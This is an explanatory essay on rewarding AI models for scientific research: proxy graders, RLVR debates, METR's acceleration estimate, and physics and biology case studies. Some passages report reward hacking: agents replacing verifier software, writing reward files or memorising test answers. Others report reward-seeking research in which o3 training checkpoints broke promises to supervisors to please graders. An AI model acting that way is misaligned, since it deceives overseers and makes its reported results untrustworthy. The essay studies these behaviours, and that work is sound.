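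Three language models judged which ideas won, and nobody carried out the ideas. The same three models also competed against the trained model, which won 54.2% of those contests, so they were judging their own ideas alongside its. The experiment shows that models can learn to propose ideas that other models expect to be influential. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that whether the ideas would work is a separate question.

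A deeper problem with using citations as the standard is that researchers cite papers not only because they are right and useful, but also because the topic is fashionable, the method is convenient or everyone else cites them. The judge seems to have learned some of these other reasons. Training on citations raised its accuracy at predicting which papers would get more attention online from 78.1% to 86.3%. A published example of its reasoning mentions "citation momentum" alongside the likely practical value of the work. The judge cannot check whether the results are true, because it is given only the abstract's claims.

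Citations let researchers judge a paper within a year or two, rather than the decades a big idea may need. For the 2025 papers, the researchers counted citations in July 2026, at most about 19 months after publication. But citations counted this early are misleading for the papers that take longest to win recognition.

### Rewards from experiments

In principle, an experiment is a better source of rewards than a judge because its result can contradict everyone's opinion. The obstacle is the wait for results, which three approaches shorten.

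| Source of the reward | Wait for a verdict | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that run on a computer | Minutes | Deciding which problems matter and which number represents success |
| Hidden results of past experiments | Almost none, since someone has already made the measurement | Making the original measurements and choosing which to use |
| Automated laboratories | As long as the chemistry and biology take | Choosing the goal and the tests that count, and some of the laboratory work |

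*K2-Horizon* describes a large collection of the computer-based kind. Software agents searched a database of about 300,000 links between papers and code for experiments that run within ten minutes on an ordinary processor. For each one they selected, an agent set up a working program, a measure of its performance and a target based on an idea in the paper. The model's job is to improve the program, and its reward is

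```
R = (m − b) / (t − b), limited to the range from 0 to 1
```

where b is the starting performance, t is the target and m is what the model achieves. If a program starts with an error of 20%, the target is 10% and the model reaches 14%, the reward is (14 − 20)/(10 − 20) = 0.6. A model that never reaches the target can still learn, because its attempts usually earn different amounts. The formula also shows a limit. A model that beats the target earns exactly as much as one that matches it, so the reward pays for catching up with a known improvement and nothing extra for surpassing it.

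Such tasks have to be tested for errors and for ways to cheat. *K2-Horizon* also describes the production of 9,220 science problems with checkable answers. On some of them, an agent could have earned full marks by replacing the software that ran the check or by writing the reward file itself. An agent could also pass a verifier that tested 25 fixed cases by memorising the 25 answers. In some problems, the official solution and the verifier shared the same wrong formula, so every correct answer failed and the problems looked extremely hard because no agent ever solved them. The developers fixed these flaws by using separate user accounts, deliberately trying to cheat and independently checking each answer.

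They also built simulators in which an agent has to experiment before it can act well, such as by testing a chemical process before changing its settings. They kept a simulator only if a strategy based on what the agent could observe beat both random actions and doing nothing. These simulators make it possible to reward an agent within minutes for learning from experiments. But a simulator contains only the causes its designer put in, so an agent could never use it to discover a cause that nobody had thought to include, such as isotopes.

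Predicting hidden results uses experiments that people have already done. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI system the data and tools for a real problem but withholds the outcome. A separate program uses that outcome to score the system's answer on a scale from a trivial guess to the best attainable result. One problem is to design the protein shell of a virus that carries gene therapy into cells. A system from the company behind the paper beat the best published results on the problem's four parts by 7%. The goal is a treatment that helps patients, but showing that it does could take years, so the score uses laboratory measurements of the shells.

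This kind of score could have rewarded Einstein for explaining Mercury's orbit. It works less well for results that a model may have read about during pretraining, and it can't be used for an experiment nobody has done. For those cases, Wang and colleagues also have a grader who does not know the outcome read the system's log and score six habits, such as considering alternative explanations and stating where a conclusion stops applying. This gives immediate feedback, but it is another rubric, and a model trained on it could presumably learn to write logs that only look careful.

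Automated laboratories produce new measurements. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes GALILEO, a system that selects biological targets for drugs and designs peptides, short chains of amino acids, to act on them. Robots make the peptides, and instruments and people test them. The system uses the results to revise its designs and its ideas about how they work. After five rounds, it had derived a general rule for designing such peptides from the results.

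Five rounds of laboratory feedback can reveal a good deal about peptides, but training a model takes thousands of steps. Feedback on this scale is much better suited to guiding a project than to training a model from scratch. Using robots also doesn't show whether the project is a good one. Yang and colleagues point out that automation can speed up work on a badly framed question without making the bad framing any easier to detect.

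### Why a proxy misleads under pressure

All these scores contain errors, and a simple calculation shows what happens when somebody selects hard for a high score. Suppose the true quality Q of research proposals follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A grader's score is

```
S = Q + E
```

where E is an independent error, also normal, with an average of 0 and a variance of 4. The grader is poor but not useless. The variance of S is 1 + 4 = 5, and only a fifth of it comes from quality. On average, then, a proposal's true quality is S/5.

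The largest of 1,000 normal values lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of S is √5, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 proposals has an expected score of 3.24 × √5 ≈ 7.25 and an expected quality of 7.25/5 ≈ 1.45. Selecting with a perfect measure would give an expected quality of 3.24.

| Proposals | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Average quality with a perfect measure |
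|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 3.85 |

Picking the winner from a larger pool does improve true quality here, but the score rises much faster. The winner of 1,000 scores five times its true quality because four-fifths of its score is luck.

Assuming normal errors is fairly optimistic. Errors are "heavy-tailed" if enormous ones are much more common than a bell curve allows, as when the grader occasionally overrates a proposal by a huge margin. With sufficiently heavy tails, the winner of a large contest is almost always the proposal with the largest error. Since the error is unrelated to quality, the winner's average quality falls back towards 0, the average for a proposal chosen at random.

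People call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to steer the economy. Its usual wording is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Training can be worse than the calculation suggests, because a model's errors aren't only random. If one attempt earns a high reward by fooling the grader, the update makes similar attempts more likely, and rare errors become common. This happened with the stories that scored ever higher on a fixed rubric without getting better. Experiments cited by Motwani and colleagues showed that true quality can even eventually fall while the proxy reward is still rising.

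More graders help if their errors are independent. Averaging four of the graders above would reduce the error variance from 4 to 1 and raise the winner's expected quality from 1.45 to 2.29. But four language models would probably share many errors because they are trained on similar text, and averaging doesn't reduce shared errors.

### Learning to please the grader

Beyond learning the quirks of one grader, a model might learn to work out what any grader rewards and supply it. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims for a good grade behaves the same as one that aims to do the task properly, as long as the grader rewards proper work.

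In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader and the company's leaders liked. Some copies read that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leaders valued honesty, and others read the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

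A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training. These were intermediate versions, not the o3 that the public used, so the results show what this training can produce before developers try to correct it.

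The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards. The two models differ in many ways, so it isn't clear why the results differed.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Guessing what the grader wants can earn reward on any task, while a trick that works only on sorting programs earns it only there. This remains a hypothesis, but researchers are developing tools to test it. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common.

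If the hypothesis is right, it is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model to do science, because open-ended research would need unusually varied tasks and unusually fallible graders. A model that sets out to satisfy its grader still has to prove the theorem when the grader is the proof checker Lean, barring a bug, but it could satisfy a panel of reviewers with a cautious, well-cited paper on a popular subject.

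### Science already runs on proxies

Human scientists work under much the same conditions, yet science still progresses. Universities hire and promote them on the basis of peer review, publications and citations, none of which measures truth. Tong and colleagues cite the philosopher David Hume, who thought a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges even though any one of them might be wrong.

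The calculation partly supports this reply. Even a grader whose scores were four-fifths noise raised the quality of the selected proposals from 0 to 1.45. A poor proxy can therefore be worth using, and the gains from rubrics, judges and citations in the experiments above are mostly real but modest.

A model in training puts far more pressure on its grader than a scientist puts on a reviewer. A scientist may submit a few hundred papers in a career, and few people find a reviewer's blind spot, so it usually goes unexploited. A model can make millions of graded attempts. Scientists also answer to many graders with different interests, including rivals who would like to prove them wrong. The amateur astronomer who said he had seen Vulcan won an award, but other astronomers kept looking for the planet and failed to find it.

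Developers can copy some of this. They can change the criteria during training, use graders with different weaknesses, and stop before the score diverges too far from the quality. To detect that divergence, they need judgments the model has never trained on, such as the human readers' verdicts on the stories. For research, such a judgment may take an expert several days or a laboratory several months. That is far too slow for the reward itself, but it may be practical as an occasional check on a faster reward.

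## Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to the rest of research?

Developers might not need a reward for scientific judgment if models learn it from training on other tasks. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which trained on maths and code, improved at science questions but still gave poor open-ended answers. We can't tell from this result whether the weakness came from the maths problems or from the verifier used to reward correct answers, because training on conversation would have changed both the tasks and the reward.

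### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the training prompts and the reward one at a time. Their main runs all started from the same 4-billion-weight base model and used the same training algorithm, with 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with the known one, or from a reward model that had learned people's preferences and scored the whole response. Only the reward model could grade chat requests, because they have no known answer.

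| Prompts and reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

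The gains in maths and code hardly depended on either choice. A model trained only on chat requests, without seeing a correct answer, scored within a point of the one trained on maths. Training with the verifier gave slightly better results on the hardest contest problems, 14.3% compared with 11.7% without it.

The results for conversation were different, because practice on maths with a verifier helped only up to a point. It raised the score from 4.3% to 29.9%, so some skill carried over, but General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3%. Higher scores required a reward model and prompts whose answers could vary in quality. With maths problems as prompts, switching from the verifier to the reward model added only 4.4 points, compared with 12.7 for questions from many subjects.

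This is good evidence about chatbots but much weaker evidence about science. The largest model had 8 billion weights. Each answer was a single response without extended reasoning, so the study didn't test long projects. The conversation test also favoured the reward model, which had learned to predict much the same kind of preference as the language model that judged the answers. A second judge gave lower scores but the same ranking. Neither judge assessed whether a model could distinguish a promising hypothesis from a dull one.

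Training on just 1,000 chat requests produced more than half of the total gain in maths, raising the score to 76.4%. A thousand requests can't teach much mathematics, so the training probably brought out skill that the model already had from pretraining.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RLVR does the same. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

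For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

The base models might have reached some correct answers by lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest arithmetic problems that a base model had solved. For 24 of the 25, at least one solution was sound. They also found, though on only two problems, that the base model already gave high probability to the solutions its trained version produced. They concluded that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. Distillation, in which a model learns from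 a stronger model's solutions, raised the success rate however many attempts the model was allowed.

One reply is that the models had been trained for too long. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 is practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve that figure, but it still concentrates the model's probability on the solutions it already produces most often. In their experiment, fifteen more passes through the training problems raised single-attempt success only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

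Chen and colleagues also followed individual problems. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the gains didn't show in the total. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the trained model beat the base model on difficult tests even when both had 256 attempts. Under GRPO, a model would learn nothing from eight failures, but their version gives every failure a negative reward, which apparently pushes the model towards something it hasn't tried.

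Later results are mixed on whether training adds new skill or only makes existing skill more reliable. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems its base model could, but solved 5.4% that the base model couldn't. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a small model as it trained on grade-school arithmetic. Its success rate within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is only three more problems out of 128. They still favour the view that training only makes existing skill more reliable, because the model's internal signals of arithmetic errors hardly changed.

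The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a problem that seems unsolvable may be one the model rarely solves. Making small skills more reliable can also produce what looks like a new ability. If a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a similar view, that RLVR builds new combinations out of steps the model could already take.

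This also seems the most sensible way to interpret the 2026 proofs. Nobody would expect a base model to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in any feasible number of attempts, even if its training data included most of the techniques. The pass@k experiments used far smaller models and much shorter problems, so they can't establish a limit for the systems behind those proofs. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the dispute unresolved, and suggests that training mostly improves reliability where a model already succeeds but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities.

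### What a loss of variety would cost

If training does remove rare successes, the model loses the answers that matter most for discovery. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that repeated attempts help when the right answer is possible but unlikely, and add little when a model's first answer is usually right. A model that has lost those unlikely answers is therefore worse for search, even if its average score has gone up.

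Suppose one in every 200 explanations that a model proposes for a puzzling result is correct. A thousand proposals would then have a 99.3% chance of including a correct one. In mathematics, a proof checker could identify it within hours. A laboratory that can test nine proposals a year would have only a 4.4% chance of testing a correct one in the first year. For that laboratory, a model whose best guess is slightly more likely to be correct may be more useful than a model with a wide range of guesses.

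The range of proposals matters much more for a whole field. A thousand laboratories testing different proposals would almost certainly test a correct one, but they might all test the same wrong idea if they each asked the same model for its top proposal. Kanke's experiment gives some reason to worry about this because, for one paper, four leading models all listed the same follow-up first.

Yue and colleagues recovered only part of the loss by increasing the randomness of the model's text generation. Chen and colleagues did better by changing the training itself to focus less on problems the model can already solve. The narrowing therefore looks like a fault in common training methods that developers can reduce, rather than a necessary result of using a verifier.

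### Todd's case that the gap will close

Benjamin Todd thinks models are only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks, and that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. In his view, verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer. He also expects skill to carry over from tasks that are easier to check, and argues that four more years of current trends would probably produce superhuman performance on many hard-to-check tasks.

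Todd supports this with every example he could find. Here are five of them, with the source of each score.

| Example | Change he reports | What supplies the score |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey LAB, a set of realistic legal tasks | From none completed in March 2026 to about 16% in November | A benchmark with a set standard for each task |
| Creative writing on Text Arena | Steady improvement among the best models | People comparing two models' texts |
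| Books that are more than a quarter AI-generated | From almost no revenue in 2023 to about 10% of the total | Buyers |
| LMCA, on judging arguments | Steady improvement over three years | Agreement with experts' ratings |
| TasteVal, on designing experiments | Faster improvement from around the start of 2026 | A program |

All five use a numerical score, because plotting a trend requires one. This is a little awkward for an argument about tasks that are hard to measure, but it would be unfair to dismiss them for it. A better test is whether the score tracks the skill in question, and how often developers could feasibly compute it.

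By that test, TasteVal is the weakest evidence for Todd's view, since a program grades every result within minutes. Sales and readers' choices are harder to get, but they measure what people like, which reward models already learn well. LMCA is stronger evidence, because no program could have replaced its experts. The legal tasks may be the closest to messy professional work, and the rise from zero to 16% in eight months is fast, but someone had already decided what each client needed.

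Todd gives strong evidence that models can keep improving at some tasks that have no verifier. But none of the examples shows a model choosing a question that turned out to matter. His estimate of a "couple of years" is much less certain for basic science, because he has no measurement of progress there.

### When is a gap growing?

To support their claim of a "growing chasm", Kapoor and colleagues observe that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that models have improved rapidly on those tasks. For open-ended research, they cite the rejected papers from the shadow evaluations.

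Whether this contradicts Todd depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose the length of checkable task a model can complete grows eightfold a year, as METR's recent doubling time of about four months implies, and that open-ended tasks are now two years behind. The table uses made-up hours to show what happens if the length of open-ended task a model can complete also grows eightfold a year, or only fourfold.

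| | Checkable tasks | Open-ended, growing eightfold a year | Open-ended, growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 64 hours | 1 hour (2 years behind) | 1 hour (2 years behind) |
| In one year | 512 hours | 8 hours (2 years behind) | 4 hours (2.3 years behind) |
| In two years | 4,096 hours | 64 hours (2 years behind) | 16 hours (2.7 years behind) |

In the middle column, the difference in hours grows enormously, but open-ended work stays exactly two years behind. Todd and Kapoor could both be right in that case. In the last column, the delay itself grows, which is more worrying than a growing difference in hours, though open-ended ability still quadruples every year.

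Showing that the delay is growing would require giving models the same kind of open-ended project at several dates and having experts grade the results the same way each time. It would also require checkable tasks that take people about as long as the projects, so that difficulty isn't confused with checkability. The grades would have to be finer than accept or reject, because a model can improve a lot before its first acceptance.

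Kapoor and colleagues don't yet have such data. Their shadow evaluations cover two questions and models from a single summer, so they are evidence of a gap at one time. The repeat tests they plan could show the trend. For now, the closest evidence of change over time is METR's observation that models' designs for new evaluations improved within a year, but this doesn't show whether open-ended work is keeping up with mathematics and code.

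### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Progress on checkable tasks could also help open-ended research indirectly, by speeding up the work of the people who build the models. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and about fifteen interviews with its staff. Its main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

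That figure is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the METR team was not unanimous.

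Readers also have to trust METR's judgment on much of the case, because they can't check the evidence behind it. METR writes that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a plausible commercial reason.

METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. Experiments also use computing power, though, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more of it for them. He uses a simple model in which

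```
software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45
```

Doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. That figure may be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers might need to be about ten times faster to double overall progress, because labour is only one input and each further improvement is harder to find. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

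Skill at checkable work can speed up research by letting people test more ideas. According to Brinsa, a researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas. The model does the programming, and a person can still choose the idea and interpret the result. Bot Mutiny notes that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff described "signs of life". The twofold figure is therefore compatible with models having poor research taste, as long as the people using them have better taste.

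### Could checkable progress remove the need for a checker?

Faster AI research might eventually produce training methods that work well without a verifier. Todd thinks that finding more efficient learning algorithms is "probably itself a verifiable task" and could happen in as little as a year. The first claim is plausible, because researchers can test a new algorithm by training a model with it and measuring the result.

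The argument works best for algorithms that need less feedback. If a model learned from experiments at R1-Zero's rate, a thousand laboratories running six-week experiments would need about 610 years to supply enough results. An algorithm that learned as much from 1/600 as many attempts would reduce this to about a year. Researchers could look for such an algorithm using only maths problems and Lean. To imitate feedback from a laboratory, they could delay some of Lean's results and deliberately make others wrong.

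Pretraining is an encouraging precedent. Its score, the probability a model gives to the next token, is easy to check. Improving that score also produced models that could hold a conversation or summarise a novel, though nobody wrote a verifier for those skills. Scientific judgment could improve in a similar way, but Yin's results suggest that skills without their own reward may improve for a while and then level off.

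Researchers would find it harder to search for an algorithm that gives a model better judgment about which problems matter, because Lean can't be used to check whether the search has succeeded. They would still need to test the model's judgment at the end, but far less often than if the test served as a training reward. Comparing 20 algorithms on ten shadow evaluations each would take 200 expert reviews, which a large company could afford. The top algorithm might have scored best because of luck or the reviewers' habits, so the company would want to confirm the result with new questions and different experts.

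Each comparison would also take a lot of computing power, because it would require training a model and letting it carry out whole research projects. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power prevents faster research. He still finds it plausible that a shortage will slow progress later, as AI does more of the labour and experiments become the scarcer input.

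## What can researchers use language models for, given this gap?

A model with poor judgment about which problems matter can still help a scientist who supplies that judgment. Anthropic's researchers already work this way when they choose an idea and leave the programming to Claude. The table shows how people and AI divided the work in three cases from physics and biology.

| | Gluon formula (2026) | Protein designs (2026) | Eye-disease drug (2025) |
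|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Physicists chose it. | People gave the model five target proteins. | People named the disease. |
| Method | Physicists derived long expressions. Models simplified them, guessed a general formula and proved it. | GPT-6.2 designed the shapes. Specialised models supplied sequences and picked candidates. | An AI system proposed a mechanism, an experiment and drugs to try. |
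| Check | Physicists compared the formula with a known rule by hand. | A partner company measured binding in its laboratory. | People tested the drugs on cells. |
| Interpretation | Physicists | People | The system analysed the data, and people judged what the results meant. |

### A formula for gluons

Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely colliding particles are to produce a given outcome. This case concerned gluons, which carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had often presumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon spins one way relative to its motion and all the others spin the opposite way. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and two colleagues thought it could be nonzero, because the usual argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a "half-collinear" way.

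One of the colleagues, Alfredo Guevara, worked out the amplitudes for this arrangement, but the expressions grew quickly, reaching 32 terms with six gluons. The team asked ChatGPT to simplify them in spring 2025, and Strominger says it "just fumbled". According to Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), he took the problem to OpenAI the following January because the team couldn't solve it but could state it precisely. This time GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. In the region the formula covers, the amplitude is always +1, −1 or 0, apart from some standard factors. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula in about 12 hours.

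Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, describe checking the formula by hand against a known rule that builds each amplitude from smaller ones. The problem resembled a mathematical one with a verifier, because the team already had a slow way to get the right answer and lacked only a faster one.

Alexandru Lupsasca, a physicist who works at OpenAI, calls this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. The models deserve credit for the formula, but Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) points out that people knew where to look, and that the idea of studying the half-collinear case goes back to work by Edward Witten and others. The half-collinear arrangement also can't occur with ordinary momenta in real spacetime, so no collider can test the formula directly. The formula's role in the wider theory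 is still unclear. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) has nonetheless extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity.

### Proteins and a drug candidate

In biology, researchers usually have to check a model's proposals in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, describes small proteins that GPT-6.2 designed to attach to five targets. For one target, the model first suggested how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes. The company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets.

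An 11% success rate can be very useful when a laboratory can tell the successes from the failures. But the rate varied by target, with 18 successes for one and one for another. If Onava tested the same number of designs for each target, 20 new designs would almost certainly include a success for the easiest target but would have about a 27% chance of including one for the hardest.

凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target. GPT-6 did much better when it started from proteins that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, small relatives of antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound.

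Binding is also a proxy, since a protein can bind its target and still be useless as a medicine. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, notes that tests for specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later.

In the third case, the AI did more of the scientific work. Robin is a system of language-model agents that the nonprofit FutureHouse presented in 2025. Its developers asked it about dry macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. Robin suggested helping certain cells in the retina clear away debris, and proposed drugs that might do this and a way to test them on cells. People ran the experiments, Robin analysed the data, and a second round identified ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment to find out how the drug worked.

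In this case, an AI system formed a hypothesis that passed a laboratory test that could have contradicted it. But people had chosen the disease, and an effect on cells in a dish doesn't show that the drug helps patients.

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) consider laboratory tests a stronger check than anything a software-only system can do for itself, though they also give an example of how such tests can mislead. An automated laboratory called A-Lab reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

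### What physicists expect

By autumn 2026, models could do far more physics than when Strominger visited OpenAI. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a leading expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for less than $3 each. On several problems, its answers seemed wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

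No model solved the remaining problem, which asked for an equation that produces a given curve. The solution involved a play on the question's wording. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers also have to make sense of imprecise data, sometimes by bending the rules. One problem is very little evidence, but it is the kind one would expect a model to miss.

In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), Suvrat Raju, who helped lead the project, said there won't be a second version. He thinks models can now do well-defined calculations roughly as hard as any that people can do. Other physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed described using models mostly for this kind of work. Juan Maldacena uses them for calculations and literature searches. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, keeps agents running around the clock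 and gives Astra one of his old papers to check each day. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he said.

Chandra and colleagues explain why this hasn't yet produced an AI-led breakthrough. A physicist needs a theory and a good question about it before starting a calculation. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is just as interesting. In the team's experience, agents are poor at changing direction like this, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. The team says it hasn't measured either weakness and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

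Some physicists expect much more. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, who Kagan-Kans says uses agents even more aggressively than Karch, guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation using only written instructions. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Demonstrates AI's Capacity for Frontier Theoretical Physics* reports that it took two weeks and more than 110 drafts, compared with about a year for people working alone. In *vibe physics*, Schwartz says the resulting paper may be his most important, for its method rather than its physics. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) quotes him telling a conference, "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." Strominger said he felt at one moment that he was working with "a creative person", though he still thinks he is irreplaceable and admits that belief may be vanity.

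虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) puts physics only about 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. That may be right for calculations, but answers to the deepest questions in physics are also harder to check. In the article, a researcher says they used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new approach to quantum gravity, but no experiment or proof checker can currently show whether it describes the world. A model might therefore propose the correct theory long before anyone could tell that it was correct.

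The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, argues that success in mathematics is little evidence of success in the rest of science, because no amount of reasoning can anticipate what a clever new experiment will find. People can't do this either, and a model can suggest an experiment worth doing without foreseeing its result.

The physicist Matthew von Hippel, who writes the blog 4gravitons, takes a position between these. He describes how Claude, for about $1,000, took a significant next step in an existing research programme by following a difficult but known recipe. He thinks we can learn a lot from this about what a physicist with $1,000 to spare can now do, but little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

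### More ideas than anyone can test

Most scientists use AI for less dramatic work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied the messages of 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's requests. Scientists often asked the model to suggest broad directions, but they usually supplied specific questions themselves and asked the model to refine or assess them, much as in the gluon case.

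Even this ordinary use seems to save a lot of time. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of this time back into research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection.

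These are scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, helped to run the study. The sample came from online panels, so Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that it may include too many frequent users. A backlog can also grow for other reasons, such as a cut in funding.

Making hypotheses easier to generate would probably increase the backlog of untested ones. Suppose a laboratory can test nine hypotheses a year and its staff think of ten. The backlog grows by one a year. If a language model helps them think of thirty, and the laboratory can still test only nine, the backlog grows by 21 a year.

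The extra ideas are valuable only if they improve the nine that get tested. If one idea in 20 is correct and the staff choose at random, the laboratory finds a correct one about every two years. If better selection makes one in ten of the tested ideas correct, it finds nearly one a year, the same gain as building a second laboratory. But most models have done no better than chance at picking the stronger of two research proposals.

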